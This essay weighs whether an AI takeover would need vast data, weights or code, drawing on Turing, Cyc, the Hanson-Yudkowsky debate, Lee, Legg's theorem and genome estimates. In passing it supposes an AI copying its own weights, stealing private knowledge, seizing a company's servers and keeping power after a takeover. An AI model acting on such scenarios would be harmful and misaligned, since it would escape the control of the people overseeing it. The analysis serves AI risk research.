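# Would an AI need vast amounts of data or code to take over? Capability requirements and estimates of catastrophic risk

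## What "a huge amount of information" could mean

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have long argued over what an AI system would need before it could threaten humanity. One common answer is that an AI cannot endanger humanity without enormous amounts of data or code. People who hold this view point to how much a civilisation has to know to do anything difficult, and to how much text and computing power present systems use. Others think a small program could be enough if it were the right one. A third group thinks it is a mistake to look for a number, because counting bytes or lines of code does not establish when a system becomes dangerous.

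Whether someone believes a takeover would require a large quantity of data or code directly affects how much risk they see. Someone who believes this can put the risk from a modestly sized system near zero, but someone who doesn't can't use the system's size to justify such a low estimate.

The harm at issue is takeover, in which an AI system or group of systems gains control over humanity's future that people cannot take back. A system that blacks out a country for a week has done great damage, but it has not taken over if engineers restore the grid and switch the system off.

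A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a system could cause a given harm if it tried, under stated conditions. The harm has to be specified because breaking into one company's network takes far less ability than takeover does. The threshold measures ability, not inclination, so a system can be above it for years and never try to cause the harm. The conditions include the available tools and time, the number of copies running and the quality of the defences. For example, a model may be above a threshold only when it has internet access.

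With these two terms the claim becomes more exact. For some kind of information, and some number N, every system above the threshold for takeover has at least N of it. This is a claim about what is necessary, so a disk full of text that sits harmlessly in a cupboard is no evidence against it. It also has no definite content until someone names the kind of information, and there are at least five candidates:

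- source code, the instructions people or machines write to build, train or run a system, counted in lines or bytes;
- training data, the text, images or experience from which a model learns, often counted in tokens (a token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word);
- weights, or parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, which hold what it has learned;
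- the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at one time;
- current information about the world, meaning facts a system needs at the moment it acts and which may have changed since training, such as a password or the software a hospital runs this month.

### How developers make and run a language model

In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *microgpt*, 200 lines of Python that train and run a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, without any outside software libraries.

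The program starts from a file of 32,033 first names. It turns each letter into a number and adds one marker for the start and end of a name, which makes 27 possible tokens. The model is a mathematical function with 4,192 weights, which start out random. In each training step, the program takes one name, runs the model over it letter by letter, and checks what probability p the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is −log p, averaged over the name. Guessing evenly among the 27 tokens would give a loss of −log(1/27), about 3.3. The program then works backwards through the calculation to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

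After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on Karpathy's laptop, the loss has fallen to about 2.37, roughly the loss from guessing evenly among 11 tokens instead of 27. The weights now reflect the rule that names rarely have three consonants in a row, which comes from the names in the training data and isn't written anywhere in the program.

To run the finished model, the program freezes the weights and feeds in the start marker. The model returns a probability for each of the 27 tokens. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until it draws the marker again. This produces plausible inventions such as "karia".

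Commercial developers follow the same outline at a much larger scale. They use about 100,000 different tokens, which are pieces of words, and train on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code that remain after filtering and removing duplicates. Training occupies thousands of processors for months. The resulting model can only continue documents, so the developers train it further on selected conversations. They then have it produce answers, score them, and adjust the weights to favour the answers that scored well. According to Karpathy, none of this changes the core algorithm.

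A trained model runs on its weights, which training fixed, and the tokens in its context window, without its training data. The window holds the user's request, any documents supplied, and the model's own output so far. Information from after training can reach the model only through that window. Developers therefore usually wrap the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, stored notes and repeated attempts. The model writes a search query or a command, the scaffold carries it out, and the result is added to the window as more tokens. This lets the system work through far more material than the window holds, a piece at a time.

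### The sizes in bytes

The companies behind the strongest closed models do not publish their parameter counts or training data sizes, so the available numbers come from open models, which are somewhat less capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens, on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes an earlier Chinese model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of smaller models whose developers released everything, including a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

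Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a better yardstick for source code than the 200-line script because it is a complete small chatbot, with code for training, testing and a web chat page. It has 8,304 lines in 44 files, by the project's own count.

In the table, each character of code counts as one byte and each token of text as about four bytes. A megabyte (MB) is a million bytes, a gigabyte (GB) a thousand megabytes, and a terabyte (TB) a thousand gigabytes.

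| Quantity | Example | Arithmetic | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | nanochat | 333,989 characters × 1 byte | 0.33 MB |
| Training data | K2-Horizon | 22 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 88 TB |
| Training data | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 132 TB |
| Weights, at 1 to 2 bytes each | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion parameters × 1 to 2 bytes | 1 to 2 TB |
| Weights, as released | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion parameters × 0.54 bytes | 865 GB |
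| Full context window, as text | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 million tokens × 4 bytes | 4 MB |
| Current information | any system with tools | depends on the task | no fixed size |

DeepSeek's training data is about 150 times the size of the resulting weights and about 400 million times the size of nanochat's code. A description of an AI as "huge" or "small" could be off by a factor of up to 400 million if it doesn't specify data, weights or code.

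The multipliers are also approximate. Four bytes per token is a convention, and nanochat's instructions for downloading data assume 4.8 characters, which would put DeepSeek's corpus at 158 TB, but the difference hardly matters here. The number of bytes per parameter has changed more. One to two was a fair assumption for Kimi K2, but DeepSeek stores most of V4's weights in four bits, or half a byte. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, gave the size of the download as 865 GB. The August version was 893 GB for 1.7 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026) in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*. Either would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Parameter counts keep growing, though, and Kimi (2026) announced K3, the successor to K2, as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion.

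The 4 MB for a full context window is the size of the text alone. To use that text, a model also keeps intermediate numbers in memory for the tokens it has read, which it uses to process later tokens. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that K3 needs 22.9 GiB (about 24.6 GB) of this working memory per million tokens. That is about 6,000 times the size of the text. The ratio varies considerably with the model's design. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only a tenth of the working memory that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed for a million tokens.

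### Why the count depends on the counter

One could try to measure how much of an AI system is learned rather than designed by comparing the size of its learned parameters with the size of its source code. The larger nanochat model has 1.9 billion parameters, which take up 3.8 GB at two bytes each, while the code takes up 0.33 MB. The ratio of about 11,000 to 1 looks like good evidence that nearly everything in such a system is learned. It also seems to bear on an old dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over accumulated "content" and general "architecture".

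The ratio is easy to change, though. Karpathy lists three edits that turn the $100 version of nanochat into one that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model: fetch more data, set the number of layers to 26, and halve the number of examples the machine handles at once so that everything fits in memory. These edits make the weights larger but barely change the length of the code. Typing a larger number doesn't take proportionally more design work. The larger file may not hold proportionally more knowledge either, since developers can often shrink a trained model a good deal before its performance suffers.

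Nanochat's count of 8,304 lines leaves out the code in the outside packages it relies on, above all PyTorch, which works out how to adjust the weights and runs the arithmetic on graphics processors. The project reports 2,004 lines of "dependencies", but those lines only record which packages and versions to install, and the packages themselves are much larger.

Because microgpt needs no packages, 200 lines is the right figure for the algorithm, but training a large model takes much more than that script. The arithmetic in a training run grows roughly with the number of weights in use multiplied by the number of tokens. Karpathy's script trains 4,192 weights on about 7,000 tokens in a minute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for any one token, and it learned from 33 trillion tokens. At the script's pace, that run would take on the order of 100 billion years. Optimised software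 and specialised chips close the gap, and the 200 lines include neither.

Deciding whether to count training data as code is even more awkward. In a passage that Willison (2022) reposted, Karpathy argues that a neural network's source code consists of its dataset and the outline of its architecture, and that training compiles the dataset into the finished program. The argument has some merit, since microgpt will produce city names if it is trained on a file of them, with no change to its 200 lines. By this count, the "code" of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 132 TB, so people who disagree about whether a dangerous AI needs vast amounts of code or very little may be describing the same system.

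Training data is no clearer a measure. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train K2-Horizon are synthetic (generated by software), so the byte count overstates how much independent evidence about the world the corpus contains. The developers trained four models on this same corpus, ranging from 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, or 7 to 72 GB at two bytes per parameter. The largest uses about 4 billion of its parameters for any one token, yet in the developers' own tests it matches or comes within a few points of a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token.

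### Building, running and knowing

Some of the confusion goes away once people say which stage of a system's life they mean. Building a dangerous system, running it, and succeeding with it have different requirements, and a huge amount of information could be necessary for only one of them.

Building an AI is the stage that takes large amounts of data. With present methods, a leading open model requires around 100 TB of text, plus the chips and months to process it. These figures reflect current practice, not the minimum that any method would need, which is why people who expect a small program to suffice often cite the size of the human genome.

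Running a model takes much less than training it. It requires a copy of the weights and machines with enough memory to use them, but not the corpus, the training code or the months of computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still needs powerful hardware, but the smaller V4-Flash is a 160 GB download, and Willison hoped to run a slightly compressed version on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. So even if building a dangerous model took an enormous corpus, a thief, or the model itself, could move it to another computer without moving the corpus. A safety rule that applied only to large collections of data would not cover such a transfer.

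The knowledge a system needs to succeed is harder to measure in bytes. Some of it would be stored in the weights, such as how networks work or how people respond to a threat, but the system would have to acquire some during the attempt. For example, an AI trying to seize a company's servers would need their current layout, which was never in its training data and may come to a few kilobytes. It might look this up, work it out, or get it from an employee.

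DeepSeek's comparison of its two models suggests that storing less knowledge weakens some of a model's abilities more than others. V4-Flash has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters and does worse on tests of factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its size. It comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tests when given more tokens to think, but it still falls behind on the hardest tasks that require tools and many steps. An attempt at takeover would presumably look more like those tasks than like a reasoning test. These are the company's own evaluations of two models, and none of the tasks resembled a takeover. If the pattern holds, the amount of knowledge a takeover would require depends on which abilities it would use.

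## The case that takeover would require vast knowledge

People who think a takeover would require vast knowledge usually start from the view that a system does difficult things well mainly because it knows a great deal about them, and that better reasoning adds comparatively little. If so, an AI able to overpower humanity would have to know an enormous amount, however good its design. Some of the first estimates of how much a machine must know are decades old, and they concern more modest goals than takeover, such as holding a conversation or having common sense.

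### Estimates from Turing and Lenat

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) estimated how much storage a machine would need for the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing leaned towards the low end and thought that most of this storage held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ bits, half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A billion bits is 125 MB, nearly 400 times the size of nanochat's source code but only about one seven-thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights.

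Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he reckoned, some sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if nothing went into the wastepaper basket. (Sixty people times a thousand digits times 365 days times fifty years is about 1.1 billion, so they wouldn't get weekends either.)

Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The machine would still end up holding a lot of information, but most of it would come from a teacher rather than programmers. Turing's storage estimate therefore supports the view that an AI needs a lot of knowledge, though his proposal also supports the view that the program itself could start small.

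The AI researcher Douglas Lenat chose to write the knowledge in by hand. He had built two programs, AM and Eurisko, that looked for new concepts by applying rules of thumb to ones they already had. AM began with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules. Both programs made surprising discoveries and then stopped finding new ones. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) attributed this to the small stock of knowledge the programs started with, since a learner can only make sense of new things by relating them to what it already knows.

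Their best illustration is Dendral, a program that Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues built to work out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space leave 42,867,912 ways of connecting the atoms. The rule that each kind of atom forms a certain number of bonds reduces this to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading one kind of measurement, the mass spectrum, bring it down to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for reading a second kind, nuclear magnetic resonance, leave one. Without the chemists' rules, searching all the candidates in the same time would have required a computer 43 million times faster.

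Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that programs perform complex tasks well primarily because they have specific knowledge about those tasks. They thought 50 to 1,000 if-then rules could be enough for competence at a narrow job. Such a program fails badly outside its specialty. For example, they imagine a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in an old car with reddish spots. A system that could handle the unexpected would also need common sense, which they estimated would require about a million "frames", entries that each describe one concept.

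They reached that number in three ways. Lenat's project counted 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each, or 900,000 in total. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky assumed that people form four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, or about 800,000 over 200,000 hours. A Japanese dictionary project allowed one frame per word for 200,000 words in each of a few languages. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because each estimate includes a guessed multiplier.

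Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a million frames to take a decade, $50 million and 200 person-years of work, which is 5,000 frames per person per year, or about 20 per working day. They expected the system to learn faster by reading once it knew enough, and to have to make its own discoveries once it reached the edge of human knowledge. The requirement is vast more in labour than in storage. If each frame took up a kilobyte, the million frames would fill 1 GB, compared with 132 TB for DeepSeek's training data.

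Lenat had started this project, called Cyc, in 1984. Lenat (1995) reported that it was moving towards the point where reading and machine learning could contribute, but the takeoff in learning never came. By the 2020s the company behind Cyc had customers and claimed about 25 million hand-coded axioms, but the developers of the strongest AI systems did not need its knowledge. This counts heavily against typing knowledge in by hand, but much less against the claim that a capable system needs a great deal of knowledge, since a system could get that knowledge some other way.

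### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing over content and architecture (the general design that learns and uses the content) in 2008, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson endorsed the lesson Lenat took from Eurisko, that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of notes on the two terms, includes a fuller statement that Hanson made in their in-person debate in 2011. He granted that some designs are better than others, but thought that vast growth requires "a big base" of knowledge, routines and strategies.

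They disagreed mainly over whether one AI could outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky thought an AI would probably, at some point, improve its own design, use the improvement to find further ones, and within weeks or even hours become far more capable than anything around it. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary after the 2011 debate, Hanson wrote that this would require powerful, undiscovered insights about thinking in general. Those insights would have to enable a system that started out knowing almost nothing to know more than the rest of the world combined within a few weeks.

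He gave several reasons to think such insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. The great accelerations in human history, including those that came with farming and industry, seem to have come from better ways of spreading innovations. Experienced AI researchers told him that new designs are usually rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes in the field came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

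Yudkowsky's most important counterexample was our own species. Humans dominate the planet while chimpanzees, our close relatives, can't do science, which suggests that a modest change in brain design had an enormous effect. Hanson answered that the human advantage was culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but it brings only minor benefits until a species has enough to support it, such as the language, free hands and wider ranges that humans had. Each human generation could then add to what the last one knew. Chimpanzees couldn't copy any of this, whereas people who came late to farming or industry could copy the leaders and still gain a lot. Hanson expected rival AI developers to be more like these latecomers. In the 2011 debate he added that the rest of us would still outcompete a group of humans with improved brains if they were isolated in a forest.

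Hanson also used a historical test case, which appears in the opening chapters of the collected posts, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. If a small group could get far ahead of the world by improving its own tools, this group had an excellent chance. But by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as the few big ones Engelbart had.

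Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a competitor's output improves its own ability. An engineer with a better text editor still has the same brain, while an AI that improves its own code may become better at improving code. The Engelbart case provides little evidence on this question because his team could improve only its tools.

This matters for takeover as well as for the speed of progress, because takeover depends on relative strength. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson lists factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks when information leaks, or when competitors share standards or need each other's products. If ability is mostly content, it consists of many small pieces, most of which others can copy or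 develop themselves. AI could then make the whole economy grow very fast without any single system becoming strong enough to defeat the rest.

This argument compares AI systems with one another, but a group of systems could also take over. A hundred evenly matched AIs might all be far ahead of humanity, and an argument about content doesn't show that they would keep each other in check or leave people in charge.

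### Lee's argument from dispersed knowledge

The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with an argument about where human knowledge is kept. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay on his site Understanding AI, he finds it entirely possible that AI will eventually outperform humans at most or all mental tasks, which he calls the "weak" thesis. He rejects the "strong" thesis that a single system will master a wide range of tasks so quickly that it can take over the world.

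He begins with chess, which he thinks misled people such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both players see the whole board and the rules are simple, so more computing power and better algorithms always produce a stronger program. Most important work isn't like this, according to Lee, because it depends at least as much on knowledge. Suppose a physics student reaches the frontier of her field after reading 20 textbooks. Another 180 textbooks wouldn't give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because they mostly repeat what she already knows. Lee expects AI systems to level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason. (He also argues that going beyond the frontier takes slow trial and error in the physical world.)

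Lee also argues that knowledge isn't interchangeable in the way computing power is. A company can use the same processors to design a rocket or analyse a novel, but knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Much valuable knowledge is also private. Rocket companies know the most about rockets and chip companies about chips, so he expects the best AI in each field to come from those companies or their partners. Armies and defence contractors know how to make weapons and are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI.

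Lee then draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning would fail because the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. No planning office could collect it all, however clever its staff. Lee thinks people who fear a single all-powerful AI make the same mistake as the planners. Lee expects many AIs with different strengths, in an economy not too different from today's.

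One of Lee's readers objected in a comment on the essay that chess isn't such a special case. No program can search every possible game, so even Lee's student project scored positions with a rule of thumb that a rook is worth five points. That number isn't in the rules of chess. People learned it by playing, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its own ways of judging positions by playing against itself. The objection is right that a system can sometimes produce knowledge instead of collecting it. But AlphaZero could play an enormous number of games because each one took almost no time or resources, and nobody can run wars or build factories that way.

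Lee's claim that knowledge isn't interchangeable gives his argument less support than it needs. Knowing French literature may not help a system design rockets, but the same system can know both subjects. Language models already combine knowledge from more fields than any person could study. Reaching the limit of human knowledge in every field at once would be a superhuman ability, even if the system went no further in any of them.

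Private knowledge is a more serious obstacle, although Lee seems to assume that an AI would get it only if the people who hold it chose to share it with an AI they distrusted. An AI might steal it or work it out from public facts. A company might also give a rented model access to its internal files so that the model can do useful work. If thousands of companies did this with the same model, its copies would together have access to all of those companies' secrets. Each copy would see only its own client's files, so the knowledge would stay dispersed unless the copies could communicate or the developer trained later models on what they saw.

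Hayek's point also applies better to running an economy than to seizing one. A planner trying to match the market must know what millions of people need and can do. An invader can threaten or disable an economy with very little of this knowledge, and conquerors have often ruled badly and kept power anyway. An AI that wanted to stay in control would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, so it would have to acquire the relevant know-how or get people to keep working for it. That would take a lot of knowledge, but perhaps much less than planning an economy well.

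### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

There is also a mathematical argument that a powerful learner cannot be simple, published in 2006 by Shane Legg, a computer scientist who later co-founded DeepMind. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* considers programs, called predictors, that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and try to guess each symbol before seeing it. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. An endless alternation of 1s and 0s, for instance, has very low complexity because a tiny program can print it.

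According to the theorem, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. In symbols,

K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, and c is a constant that stays the same whatever n and p are.

The proof uses a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always repeat the previous symbol. The sequence therefore starts with 1. The predictor's next guess is 1, so the second symbol is 0. Continuing this way gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor gets every symbol wrong even though the sequence is very simple.

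One could repair the predictor by having it guess 0 twice and then repeat the symbol from two places back. It would then learn the alternating sequence. But taking the opposite of each new guess produces the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, and the repaired predictor gets every symbol of it wrong.

The same trick defeats any predictor. A program can generate the sequence that defeats it by running the predictor and flipping each prediction, so the program is longer than the predictor by only a small fixed amount. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the one that defeats it must have complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity can't be much less than n. Legg also shows that a predictor with complexity only slightly above n is enough, so this bound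 is close to the true minimum.

This result concerns the worst case, because the predictor has to learn every sequence up to the limit. A simple predictor can still learn particular sequences far more complex than itself. If a billion coin tosses are followed by endless 0s, a program that always guesses 0 will be right every time after the tosses end, although no short program could generate the whole sequence.

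Legg also proves that a single short program, given unlimited computing time, can learn to predict every sequence whose nth symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all n beyond some point. It tries more and more candidate programs for longer and longer, and predicts with the first one that matches everything seen so far. For the hundredth symbol the limit is already about 10³⁰ steps, so the sequences this program can't learn are practically impossible to compute. If our world contains no such sequences, the theorem doesn't rule out a short program that could learn to predict it.

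That short program would be far too slow to be practical. Legg notes that the theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes running time, since flipping an answer takes almost no extra time. But the sequences in the proof are made by running one particular predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction, and weather and chemistry don't work that way. A human opponent with a copy of an AI could in principle use it like this, so the proof is more relevant to a conflict than to learning about nature.

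Even then, Legg's result gives no figure for takeover, because nobody knows what n a takeover would require. It also doesn't show that takeover would require enormous training data. K(p) measures the predictor's complexity before it has seen any of the sequence, including any knowledge its designers built in, and Legg allows the predictor unlimited data after that.

### What language models did to the argument

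Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among researchers' wishes that they thought would not come true. Language models have since acquired broad knowledge in almost exactly this way. Their developers train a very large network on a very large amount of text, using one general method that Karpathy's microgpt implements in 200 lines of code. Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned for people to type in common sense first so that the machine could then learn by reading, but language models learned by reading without that first stage.

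Language models are trained on vast amounts of text, as one would expect if broad capability requires vast knowledge. Their knowledge comes largely from what people have written down. No one has built a comparably broad system by training a clever design on almost no text.

Events had tested several of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions by 2023, and the results were mixed.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome by 2023 |
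|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | Almost no chance | Yudkowsky was right |
| Would AI or a computer copy of a human brain come first? | The brain copy, by a small margin | AI | AI was far ahead |
| Would AI designs converge and improvements spread easily? | Yes | Only with difficulty | Mostly as Hanson expected |
| Would human-level AI need great computing power? | Stressed hardware more | A 2008 desktop might do | Closer to Hanson |
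| Would accumulated human knowledge be essential? | Very important | A good design could skip much of it | Disputed |

Hanson comes out a little ahead on this count, although someone who gives Cyc enough weight could call it a draw. People who have reviewed the debate disagree about who was right. On sharing, most developers have settled on one type of network, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps many applications. But combining two models by averaging their weights generally works only if they started from the same initial weights. Developers also tend to train new models from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation better. Training one model on another's output is an easier way to pass on knowledge than averaging weights.

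The importance of human knowledge is harder to judge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of accumulated human skill had been unnecessary. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information, did start from records of human play. General language models depend on human writing far more heavily, and they are a better guide to a system that would have to deal with the whole world.

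Still, some readers deny that language models vindicate Hanson. They think he expected people to engineer many separate skills, so he should have been surprised that one fairly simple network produced such a range of abilities. Yudkowsky has said much the same, although it's hard to find a clear prediction of this kind in his side of the original exchange.

The debate is confusing partly because "content" can mean knowledge that people build in or knowledge that a system learns. The notes on Issawiki suggest separating the top-level program, which can be simple, from the model it learns, which can be full of messy detail. In these terms, a language model has a simple design and an enormous amount of content. Yudkowsky was right that people wouldn't have to write the detail themselves, though there is a lot of it, as Hanson expected.

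It's less clear that the content must keep coming from people. Some developers now train partly on synthetic text, as K2-Horizon's did. This only somewhat weakens the case that AI needs an ever-growing human record, because the models that generate synthetic text usually learned from human writing first.

Many developers can collect public text, so it is unlikely to give one system a lasting lead over the others, as Hanson would expect. For the same reason, a shortage of public knowledge no longer holds back any leading system, so public text is also a poor basis for reassurance about takeover. Anyone who puts the risk from current systems near zero because they think takeover requires vast knowledge has to say which knowledge those systems still lack. The best candidates are the private databases of organisations and the know-how that people carry in their heads, both of which Lee named.

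## The case that a small program could be enough

People who think a small program could be enough usually start from the human brain. Groups of people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons using brains that each grew from the instructions in a single fertilised egg. If those instructions are short, a short description of a very powerful learner already exists, though it may not be possible for anyone to write something similar for a computer.

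### How long the instructions are

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the total is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 MB. That's over 2,000 times the size of nanochat's source code, but less than a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights. The 775 MB is an upper limit on the brain's inherited design because the same DNA also specifies the liver, the hair follicles and the rest of the body.

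The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a much lower figure in a talk at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Much of the genome is repetitive, and he thought compression would bring it down to about 50 MB. He assigned half of that to the brain, which left 25 MB, or about a million lines of code. The step to 50 MB is the weakest, because ordinary lossless compression doesn't shrink DNA nearly that much. The figure makes sense only if most of the genome adds nothing to the design.

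John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, had recently turned to AI research when he gave an even lower estimate in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, would take tens of thousands of lines of code rather than millions, and one person could write that much.

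Carmack's figure of tens of thousands of lines would be generous for the training code of a language model, since nanochat has only 8,304 without its outside packages. The bold part of his forecast is that AGI won't need a large collection of separate, specialised programs.

### Whether a genome is like a program

The biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's argument on his blog within days. He argued that a genome holds molecular tools and rules for switching them on and off in response to a cell's surroundings, not a program for a brain. The brain takes shape as billions of cells divide, move and signal to one another, and nobody can work out the result from the DNA sequence alone. A single brain protein takes up only a few bytes in Kurzweil's arithmetic, but explaining what it does means describing the many other molecules it interacts with.

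Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reconstruct the brain from the genome. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, and his answer required only an upper limit on how much design information evolution could have passed on.

Kurzweil is right about the limit. Development is complicated, but a complicated process doesn't produce useful design by itself. Some video games generate an entire landscape from a short seed number. If a player wants a particular arrangement of hills and rivers at a particular spot, and describing it takes 100 bits, they would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find it. The information that specifies the arrangement has to go into the choice of seed. Similarly, random DNA makes proteins that fold intricately and do nothing useful. The features that make a newborn's brain work have to come mostly from the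 DNA that natural selection kept. The egg also contributes machinery, but genes specify most of that too.

Myers's objection is stronger against the conversion from megabytes of DNA into lines of code. The genome can be short because a living cell already supplies the chemistry that acts on it. A computer would have to simulate that chemistry. The laws of physics are compact, so the combined program might still be short, but nobody could run it for a whole brain in any reasonable time. Legg's universal predictor had the same defect. A practical program would have to produce the brain's abilities some other way, and we can't infer its length from the genome. It might be longer than 25 MB because it couldn't rely on the cell's chemistry, or much shorter because it wouldn't have to grow blood vessels.

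### What a brain picks up after birth

The human genome is also far too small to list the connections in an adult brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) compare humans with the worm *C. elegans*. A full table of the connections between the worm's 302 neurons would take about 90,000 bits, or a few times that with the strength of each connection included, and its genome can hold about 200 million bits. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 10 billion neurons, and a list of their connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. This is 125 TB, about 160,000 times the 775 MB in the human genome.

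So the genome must give general rules for wiring, and much of the rest must come from experience, in the way that microgpt gets its facts about names from training rather than from its code. An adult brain can therefore hold a great deal of information even though its inherited design is short.

Much of what people learn also comes from other people. Humans 30,000 years ago had almost the same genome as we do, but no science and no means of taking over the planet. Hanson would say that accumulated culture made the difference. The usual answer is that humans produced this culture themselves, without an outside teacher. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had never been exposed to a grammatical language created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. Still, it took many millions of people thousands of years to get from language to physics. A newly built learner could skip most of that by reading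 what those people wrote, but then it would rely on a large store of knowledge.

### An experiment with artificial genomes

Some animals can do complicated things with hardly any learning. A spider can build a web soon after birth, and a monkey fears snakes. Shuvaev and colleagues wanted to know how a short genome could specify a network that already works, so they built an artificial version.

They used two neural networks. The larger one, the p-network, does a task and stands for the brain. The smaller one, the g-network, stands for the genome. Each neuron in the p-network has a label made of binary digits, a little like the molecular markers on the surface of a real cell. The g-network takes in the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole p-network. Because the g-network has far fewer parameters than the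 p-network has connections, it can't store each connection separately and has to learn rules for generating them.

The researchers trained the p-network on its task for a few steps, then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights. They used the g-network's approximation of those weights as the p-network's new starting point and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well a freshly generated p-network did before any training of its own.

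The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The p-network had about 600,000 parameters. Its accuracy rose from 10% with random starting weights to about 98% after about 20 passes through the training data.

| Compression of the p-network | Accuracy before any training |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10% |
| 1,038-fold | 79% |
| 470-fold | 91% |
| 322-fold | 94% |

At 322-fold compression, the g-network had only about 2,000 parameters. When the researchers shuffled the weights it produced, accuracy fell back to 10%, so the g-network must have encoded which connections were strong and which were weak, not just the right mix of the two.

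However, when the researchers used the compressed digit network as a starting point for recognising clothes, it learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. They suspected that the digit task was too simple and that the network had fitted the peculiarities of that task. On more complex problems, they found that compression did help networks learn new tasks.

This is good evidence that a small set of rules can specify a much larger working network, but weaker evidence about a takeover. The compression was about a thousandfold at most, while the gap between genome and cortex is more than a hundred times larger. The experiment also compressed a finished skill, which is closer to a spider's ability to build a web than to a person's ability to learn chemistry. And the researchers found the 2,000 numbers by training on a large set of digits, so the short description depended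 on a lot of data, much as the genome depended on a very long period of evolution.

### Byrnes's estimate for one gaming computer

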